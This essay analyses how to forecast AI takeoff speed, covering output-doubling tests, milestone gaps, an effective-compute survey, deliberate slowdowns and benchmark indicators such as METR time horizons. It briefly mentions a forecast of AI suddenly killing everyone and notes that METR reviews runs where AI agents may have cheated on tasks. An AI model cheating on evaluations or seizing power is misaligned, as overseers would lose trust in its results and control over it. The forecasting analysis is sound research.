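Takeoff speed is how long AI takes to get from one stated level of capability or impact to a much higher one. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that takeoff would probably be slow, and gave a testable definition of "slow" in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. The four-year interval has to finish before the one-year interval starts. Otherwise a question about slow takeoff would almost always resolve yes, because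 a year in which output doubles is normally also the end of a four-year interval in which it at least doubled.

Even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would be very fast, since doubling output in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual 3%.

Christiano chose world output because the dispute was about the world just before superintelligence. Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to arrive first and transform the economy, so that annual growth would reach 20% or 30% before going any higher. People who expected a fast takeoff thought these weaker systems would matter little by comparison. World output reflects this difference without requiring a decision about which capability counts, and Christiano thought it a good guide to other large effects of AI, including military ones.

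Christiano later worked through a simple case in a reply to the essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. In this case, AI can replace people at any task, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce. In the table, people's output stays constant.

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
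|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 200% | 2.9 times | Slow |
| 3 times | 100% | 2.0 times | Borderline |
| 4 times | 50% | 1.5 times | Fast |
| 10 times | 13% | 1.1 times | Fast |

In this model, the answer depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three each year. Christiano thought it was already growing faster than that, but expected other factors to slow the takeoff, mainly because people and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. Christiano first gave a fast takeoff a 30% probability, then raised it to 40–50%, almost all of it for scenarios close to the dividing line.

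When the outcome is that close to the threshold, the choice of how to measure output could decide the answer. Christiano expected takeoff to be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending on the value assigned to AI research. The standard way of adding up goods also hides extreme progress in one part of the economy. If AI makes half the goods in a fixed basket ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If it makes them ten thousand times cheaper, the same money still buys only 2.0 times as many.

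Output may also barely respond to AI until very late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that AI starts as such a small part of the economy that even steady, rapid growth in AI output hardly affects the total until AI is close to transformative. In the last row of the table, AI output rises from about 1% of human output to 13% in the year before the one-year doubling starts.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the test in 2021, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. One reason was that regulation would limit AI's effect on growth. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so a faster designer would change little. Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI with 95% of the technology of a world-changing one would have even 10% of its impact. On this view the question might never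 resolve, since no one would be alive to publish economic statistics. Yudkowsky was willing to argue for "no" only if an AI consuming the solar system counted as a doubling of output.

In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano argued that AI could easily add trillions of dollars a year before becoming superintelligent, and that the people who found a slow takeoff hard to imagine were mainly those who expected transformative AI in the 2020s rather than the 2030s. So the test partly measures when advanced AI arrives. Someone who moves their forecast for advanced AI from 2035 to 2028 should give a fast takeoff a higher probability, even if their view of how AI improves hasn't changed, because businesses will have had less time to adopt the earlier systems.

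Metaculus put Christiano's test to forecasters in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). In April 2025, the community forecast, based on 221 people, gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. At about the same time, the forecast was 61% for a milder version, in which an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year doubling.

The 57% is hard to reconcile with another forecast. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked whether any four-year doubling would happen before 2050, and forecasters gave that 43%. Christiano's test is scheduled to resolve in 2050 and can't resolve yes by then without such a doubling, so the chance of a yes by then should be at most 43%. Forecasters on the first question may have been counting doublings after 2050, but they probably ignored futures in which output never doubles that fast. If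 so, the chance of a yes by 2050 is about 25% (0.57 × 0.43), the chance of a no is about 18%, and the test will most likely resolve neither way by then.

Other forecasts make "neither" look even more likely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent expected GDP growth of 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts forecast about 4%, which would double output in about 18 years. A panel described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* linked rapid AI progress to a doubling of the GDP growth rate in advanced economies, which is easy to misread as a doubling of GDP.

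Growth models that assume full automation give much higher growth rates. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. At that rate, output doubles in 4.2 years, so this scenario would narrowly miss Christiano's four-year mark. When they assume full automation within five years, output doubles every four years.

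The biggest problem for anyone hoping to act on the answer is that it could come too late. If output started growing by 19% a year in January 2028, the official figures wouldn't confirm a four-year doubling until 2032, and by then an explosion that began inside AI companies could be over.

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests an intermediate measure, the speed of progress in physical technology. It is the number of years of progress, at the average pace of the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, that each calendar year brings once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. This avoids waiting for new inventions to spread through the economy. But someone would have to decide how many years of progress a new battery represents, and a resolver could make that kind of judgment more easily for one published figure, such as energy density, than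 for physical technology as a whole.

### The time between two milestones

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Takeoff starts when AI could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and ends when it could readily perform all of them. Davidson expected this to take about three years, but expected the move from AI actually performing 20% of the tasks to performing more than 95% to take about ten, assuming AI is safe to deploy. The expected answer to a forecasting question is therefore roughly three times as long if the question is about the tasks AI performs rather than those it could perform.

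Davidson's best guess was that the final system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. That increase takes 5.7 years if effective compute grows fivefold each year, and two years if it grows a hundredfold each year. Davidson considered both growth rates possible once AI could do 20% of the tasks.

The size of the gap is just as uncertain. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and enlarging an AI model that much would take about ten times the training compute, which suggests a much smaller gap. But the gap could be large if AI is unusually good at some tasks and poor at others. People have perhaps automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly farm work, using methods that helped little with the rest. AI could likewise do 20% of today's tasks long before it can do them all.

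Davidson gave probabilities for three versions of the interval, all assuming that AI able to do every cognitive task arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | All cognitive tasks | AI research tasks only | All cognitive tasks, if the final system is much easier to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

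The interval for research tasks is longer because it starts earlier. Davidson expected AI research to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all tasks, it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research and speeding it up. The last column shows the results if the final system needs about 100,000 times less compute than Davidson's median estimate. Someone quoting "Davidson's probability of a takeoff in under a year" could mean 10%, 25% or 40%.

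The AI Futures Project uses different milestones. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a story that begins with unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, about two and a half years later. According to a note added in November 2025, their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, and their medians were later. This makes it hard to infer a forecast of the gap between milestones from the story, because the time between the most likely dates of two milestones needn't be the most likely time between them, and the same is true of medians.

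In the project's November 2026 forecasts, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such an AI would also qualify as a Superhuman AI Researcher, and none existed when they wrote. Someone who gives 50% to the later milestone arriving before 2028 therefore gives at least 50% to a gap of no more than 14 months between the two.

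Such forecasts can depend on how quickly AI systems' research taste improves, which nobody has measured well. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, notes that takeoff speed in the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to this rate. On this test, the amount of compute that a model's taste is worth has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-5.2, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points. At that rate, the improvement in taste from a ten-point gain would be equivalent to having 4.5 times as much experiment compute, with a range of 2.2 to 9.4 times. *TasteVal* describes its results for the AI Futures Model as naive extrapolations.

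### How a wrong endpoint spoils the gap

The measured gap between two milestones equals the true gap plus the error in the end date minus the error in the start date. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of one year, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 1.4 years. This matters little if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts one year, the later milestone will appear to come first about a quarter of the time. Gap questions are therefore least reliable when takeoff is fast. An error that affects both dates equally cancels out, so the same resolver should date both milestones using the same tests.

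Cotra says that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean a milder kind of AGI, so they appear to expect a longer takeoff. This error doesn't cancel out across forecasters. Two people could agree on when every future AI system will arrive and still forecast takeoffs of one year and five years, because they measure from different systems.

A similar ambiguity affects the main Metaculus question on this subject. casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median fell from 42.2 months, when 283 people had forecast, to 32.6 months by late October 2025. This could mean that forecasters now expect a faster takeoff, or only that they now expect weak AGI later. Asking the same people to forecast both dates would show which.

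The spread is also wide. In late October 2025 the middle half of the distribution ran from 9 to 135 months, and casens's question had earlier shown almost 11% beyond 600 months. Another question concerns the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent "oracle". Its median was lower, at 22.4 months, which makes sense if any superintelligent AI could also serve as an oracle. But its upper quartile was 159 months, higher than the 135 for superintelligence. Different people answered the two questions, and neither group had to make its forecasts consistent with the other's.

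Even the order of two milestones can be uncertain. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world* (2021) asked about the time between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% higher than in any previous year. The median put the two milestones about four years apart, but the middle half of the distribution included outcomes in which either one came first.

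Traders on Manifold can bet on whether six months or fewer will pass between the site's users declaring AGI and declaring superintelligence. Monthly polls decide both dates. The poll on weak AGI leaves AGI undefined, except that a weak system needn't be able to manipulate the physical world. When the market opened, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed. The polls are easy to check, but they measure when opinion changes. A popular product launch or a new group of users could move either date by several months, which is as long as the interval traders are betting on.

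### A threefold acceleration in effective compute

Questions about the rate of progress can avoid defining AGI or superintelligence. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 10 superforecasters and 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Their main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow in some two-year period by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

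If effective compute grew tenfold each year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold over the six years. The threshold is then a millionfold rise in two years, or a thousandfold each year, which is a doubling about every five weeks. The threshold depends heavily on the historical growth rate. It would be a rise of about 16,000 times if the historical rate were fivefold a year, and about 11 million times if it were fifteenfold. Someone would have to establish that rate before the question could resolve.

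Read literally, the question also requires the whole two-year period to fall before 2029, so it must start by January 1, 2027. If progress continues at its old rate throughout 2027, the other five years' worth must come in 2028. A forecaster who thought the period only had to *begin* before 2029 would put the deadline almost two years later.

Because effective compute combines hardware and software, a surge in hardware could cause the question to resolve yes without any feedback loop. Suppose each normally supplies half the growth. If software kept to its old pace, training compute would have to grow five times as fast as usual, or about 100,000-fold in two years. That is hard to imagine, and both groups of forecasters thought a significant acceleration in physical compute unlikely. A smaller hardware surge could still lead to a yes by reducing how much software needs to speed up. Software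 would have to improve five times as fast as usual if compute grew at its usual rate, but only four times as fast if compute growth doubled. Under Cotra's assumptions about research, that reduces the labor uplift needed from at least 25 to at least 16.

The increase in effective compute between two models is how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, with about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. Nobody can run that experiment for a millionfold gap, and no single benchmark would give both models meaningful scores. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore imagined a panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. Unless someone sets up such a panel, nobody can score the forecasts.

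The median probability of the acceleration was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the part of effective compute most likely to speed up sharply. METR also asked how several hypothetical test results would change the forecasts.

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
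| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concludes that this condition resolves most of the disagreement, and the difference between the groups' forecasts falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But nearly all of that change comes from the superforecasters. If we treat their medians as one person's forecasts, they can't have thought the condition more than 44% likely, because 0.44 × 18% already accounts for the full 8%. If they gave it 30%, their forecast after a "no" would be 3.7%, and learning whether the condition was met would remove about 9% of their uncertainty. A "yes" would barely change the experts' forecast, perhaps because they already expected AI to beat people at such projects or doubted that it would matter.

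The survey's experts and superforecasters would both have learned little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many forecasters already expected that to happen by 2027. One forecaster also doubted that the tasks required the novelty and open-ended planning that research does. The groups disagreed about a third kind of evidence, a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. If that happened, the survey's experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more skeptical.

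With only eight experts, one person changing their answer could move these medians substantially. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science, and three had neither an advanced degree in an AI-related area nor research experience in machine learning. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

Summaries can also distort these forecasts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' 20% and the superforecasters' 8%, then states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI beats people on month-long projects. The 18% is the superforecasters' estimate, and it is lower than the experts' original 20%.

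The groups disagreed far more about the social effects of AI. METR asked about four extreme events, using indicators such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups' forecasts rose when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap did not close.

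Some of this may come from participants reading the same words differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. METR also saw signs in the written explanations that participants had interpreted the terms differently. Its own summary of the survey gives two baselines, the six years from 2018 to 2024 and the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. If progress was faster in the later period, three times that rate is a higher bar. Before forecasting, participants could have shown that they understood the threshold by applying it to a concrete case, such as how large a jump they would expect between two models released a year apart.

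### When people slow AI down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown can change the answers to all these questions without showing whether an unrestrained explosion was possible, so forecasters now have to predict politics as well as technology. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

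If companies develop new systems more slowly but keep selling the existing ones, businesses have more time to adopt them. That makes it more likely, under Christiano's test, that output doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year. If governments instead restrict the use of AI, output may never double.

A pause lengthens the gap between two milestones only if it falls between them. A nine-month pause in the middle of a one-year takeoff produces a 21-month gap, but the same pause before the first milestone leaves the gap at one year. It could even shorten the gap if companies kept buying chips during the pause and could then scale up faster. For the METR question, six months without progress would mean the other 18 months had to average four times the old rate instead of three.

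A question that treats any announced delay as a slowdown could be annulled by an event that barely affects its answer. On November 30, 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Smaller-scale research continued. The following month, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

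Lifland and colleagues deal with the problem by forecasting dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Davidson similarly expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence unless people chose to go slower, which Davidson thought they should. These statements seem to be about what would happen if nobody intervened. A conditional question is about how often the event happens in the futures where nobody does intervene, which is different because people are more likely to intervene when they can see an explosion coming.

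Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI progress would triple in speed if left alone. If it would, there is a 50% chance that people deliberately slow it down first. If it wouldn't, the chance of a deliberate slowdown is only 5%. A question that is annulled after any such slowdown should get a forecast of about 26%, because annulment removes half of the fast futures and few of the slow ones. Reading that 26% as the chance that progress would triple if left alone would underestimate it by 14 percentage points.

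*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends asking how forecasts change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Asking this is useful for a government choosing between policies, but the forecasts would have the same selection problem. The simplest remedy is to ask the main question unconditionally and ask separately about a slowdown. Anyone who wants the counterfactual number can ask for it as an opinion, since no event will settle it.

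### A set of questions covering all three approaches

These questions keep the main idea of each approach but change the parts most likely to spoil the answer.

1. Which will the World Bank's first-published figures for world output at constant prices show first: a year with at least twice the output of four years earlier, or a year with at least twice the output of the year before? The possible answers are the four-year doubling, the one-year doubling, and neither for any year up to 2045. If both first appear in the same year, the one-year doubling counts as first. If the World Bank stops publishing, the International Monetary Fund's figures replace its own.
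2. Will the World Bank's first estimate of world output growth be 10% or more for any year from 2027 to 2030?
3. An independent evaluator agrees to run the same 300 AI research tasks every month on the best systems it can access. The tasks range from writing code to choosing projects. How many months will pass between the first month in which one system matches professional researchers on at least 50% of the tasks and the first in which one does so on at least 90%? Forecasting opens only if the first result is below 50%. The question is annulled if no system reaches 50% before 2030, and resolves as "not reached" if none reaches 90% before 2035.
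4. Will the highest score of any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise, over some 12-month period between January 1, 2027 and January 1, 2030, by at least three times its average yearly rise from January 1, 2024 to January 1, 2026? All scores must come from the version of the index in use on January 1, 2030. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing the index, the last version counts.
5. If question 4 resolves yes, will Epoch AI, METR or the UK AI Security Institute publish an estimate before 2031 that AI systems doing AI research caused at least half of the increase over the old rate?
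6. Before January 1, 2030, will laws, agreements or their own public commitments prevent at least two of the three developers with the highest-scoring models on that index from starting a training run larger than their previous largest for at least 90 days in a row?

The third answer to question 1 removes the ambiguity in Metaculus' 57%, and question 2 gives an earlier signal. Question 3 uses one evaluator and one set of tasks for both dates, and stops at 90% so that a few odd tasks can't delay resolution. But somebody has to pay for the tests, perhaps for eight years. Question 4 uses a public number instead of a hypothetical panel, though it misses systems that companies keep private, and a point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level. Question 5 distinguishes a feedback loop from a surge in hardware. Anthropic's delay wouldn't count under question 6, because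 it involves one company and Amodei promised only six weeks.

Cotra distinguishes people who expect software alone to produce vastly superhuman AI within months, people who think AI first has to automate the physical work of making chips and robots, and people who expect no takeoff. The table shows roughly how each group should answer if nobody slows AI down.

| Expected takeoff | First doubling of output | Months from 50% to 90% of research tasks | Tripled rate on the index |
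|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by software, within months | In one year | Fewer than 12 | Yes |
| Driven by software and physical automation, over years | In four years | 12 or more | Uncertain |
| None | Neither | Many more, or "not reached" | No |

Question 4 can help tell the first group from the third by 2030. People who expect a slower takeoff driven by physical automation may have to wait for the output figures, because a year of rapid software progress would also fit their view.

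## Indicators from benchmarks and timed tasks

Most of these questions won't resolve for years, so forecasters look for leading indicators, measurements available now that are supposed to help predict research automation, labor uplift and faster progress. A good indicator passes four tests.

1. It moved before the outcome. A score that rises only after research has sped up comes too late to be a warning.
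2. It tracked the outcome. Big changes in the indicator went with big changes in the outcome, and small ones with small ones.
3. It kept measuring as AI systems improved. Many benchmarks stop separating models once the best ones solve nearly everything.
4. It was hard to inflate. AI companies train on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, sometimes without intending to.

The easiest test for an indicator to pass is whether it moved first, because nearly every measure of AI went up between 2023 and 2026. Nearly all of them therefore moved before METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

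### How METR turns success rates into hours

Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that this makes them poor tools for forecasting, because nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the AI systems of 2035. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by putting very easy and very hard tasks on one scale, based on how long they take people.

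*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks: 66 single steps that take a person seconds, 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven eight-hour research problems. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the longer tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For example, if two people finish in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, the task counts as a 3-hour task. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times.

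For each model, METR fits the curve

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x). The fit chooses *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural ones, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*).

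Suppose a model completes two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks. A success curve with a two-hour horizon fits both results exactly and gives the predicted success rate at other task lengths.

| Task length for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model's 80% time horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so its success rate fell with task length about as steeply.

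A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks much faster than people do, and their chance of success differs from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. A note on the measure's limits by one of its original authors (METR, 2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

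### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated that year's doubling time at about 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

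METR revised its time horizon estimates in January 2026, using more long tasks. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reported that the horizon for recent models doubles every 3.5 months, which multiplies it by about 10 each year instead of 3.3. The pace had hardly changed by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a figure of 3.6 months from The Information.

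Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, almost four doublings short of a month of human work (167 hours). Models would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or a year later if it is seven months.

Part of the speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models' time horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, so progress in those years probably looked faster than it was. This can't explain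 the fast doublings since then, because Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily on longer tasks.

### When the tasks ran out

A horizon estimate needs some tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 the best models were solving many of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimates became very uncertain.

| Model | Announced | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours |
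| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task could have moved that model's estimate to 8 hours or to 20 (Timothy B. Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were at the longest lengths. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses.

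Longer tasks are expensive to time. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. A reply under *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that longer tasks are also less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

The method can also introduce errors. METR (2026) concluded that noise in the human times probably inflates the best models' 50% horizons and deflates their 80% horizons. Correcting for it might lower the 50% figures by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found a bias in the other direction, because METR ignores people's failed attempts. Counting them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

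The doubling time is much less sensitive to these errors, because most of them affect all models alike. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, although that analysis couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. I would therefore write a question about the doubling time over a stated period rather than "Will any model reach a 48-hour horizon?", since the answer to that could depend on a single task.

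*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could have inflated its score by training on those topics, even by accident. METR keeps most of the tasks themselves private and has people review runs in which the AI may have cheated. A reply under the post notes that gaming can't easily explain a six-year trend that other datasets reproduce. Gaming could still explain a few months of unusually fast progress by one company.

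### Tasks a computer can grade and messier work

METR's original tasks all have answers that a computer can check, so companies can train models on similar tasks, and progress may be slower on messier work.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point lowered success by about 8%, but models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half. That is reassuring, but the average task scored only 3.2 points and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper scores between 9 and 15 on the same scale.

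*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's scale with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from the Epoch Capabilities Index, Naam estimated that the best models of September 2026 should have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios were 33 and 41 when Naam compared estimates for the same models.

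Some of this gap could come from whose time is measured. METR times outsiders who are new to a project. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is the time its employees would take, the same work might take a METR contractor between one and four hours.

Another reply to Naam is that some workplace tasks are impossible for anyone. If 15% are, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On the simple curve above, that alone cuts the 80% horizon to a quarter of its length.

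Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, and a fixed difference in how people time tasks wouldn't cause that. But the data cover only four months at one company. If the horizon on real work lags by a constant factor of 33, it is five doublings behind, or about a year and a half. If it has a longer doubling time, the lag will keep growing, and forecasts based on METR's chart will be further off each year.

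METR's latest statement doesn't settle which of these is right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

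The time horizon passes the first test. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), early 2025 models were still slowing experienced developers down. The horizon was already doubling quickly then, and later models do seem to speed developers up. It tracks the direction of research automation but not its size. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, the horizon rose at least sixteenfold, while estimates of labor uplift went from roughly nothing to between 1.6 and 4. It could be measured well until early 2026, when the tasks ran out, and it is moderately hard to inflate. It remains the best public indicator for software work, as long as nobody converts its hours directly into research speed.

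### What RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified foretold

The seven eight-hour tasks come from RE-Bench and involve open-ended research engineering. Since people can keep improving their results for as long as they like, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Leading models were still below that level in early 2025. By February 2026, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was longer than any RE-Bench task, so the fitted curve gave it a better than even chance of passing each one. Because all seven tasks are the same length, they are of little use for measuring progress beyond that point.

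Success on eight-hour research tasks predicted success on longer ones, but not full automation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview completing two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. METR (2026) tested the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 in September 2026 and saw a substantial improvement on tasks that a computer can check, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. RE-Bench was an early sign that AI would do more of the engineering, but it stopped being informative within about a year.

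SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from large open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. A comment under *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025) puts the best score at about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% that August. Mythos Preview reached 93.9% in April 2026.

The last few points of a benchmark are hard to interpret because some tasks may be broken. Lee's example is MMLU, an older knowledge test. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum thread, one commenter had worked out how to convert SWE-bench scores into time horizons. Another used this conversion to calculate that the horizon had grown 5.7-fold in 61 days, doubling every 24 days. But the first commenter had never published the method because, without knowing the highest possible score, the horizons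 "could really be anything".

We can learn little from the supposed jump, because the horizon would change almost as much if 5% of the tasks were impossible and we didn't know it. On the simple curve, the horizon is proportional to the odds of success. At a 93.9% success rate, the odds are about 15 to 1. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, the model failed only 1.1 out of every 95 fair ones, and the odds are 85 to 1.

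Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose before companies reported large increases in the amount of code written by AI, so they were a useful early sign of that increase. They were much less useful for predicting the speed of research. METR's *Progress Report* links to METR's finding that many solutions that pass the tests wouldn't be accepted into the real projects. Scores are also easy to inflate because the problems come from public code. A forecaster in 2026 can learn almost nothing from another point on the benchmark.

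### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index drew on 37 benchmarks by one count in spring 2026. Its method resembles METR's curve, but it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores instead of human completion times. Epoch AI assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models near the maximum score on older ones, so the index can track progress for longer than individual benchmarks can.

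Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The scale has no natural zero or unit, and a point doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of work, money or research speed.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years, or about one point every 26 days. In November, its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which is about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later.

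Models with high benchmark scores don't yet do reliable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index.

*METR Time Horizons* observes that the index began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, at about the same time as the time horizon did. AI doing AI research can't have been the main cause, because AI gave engineers little or no measurable uplift until at least a year later. A question on whether the index's growth rate would double could therefore have resolved yes without any feedback loop.

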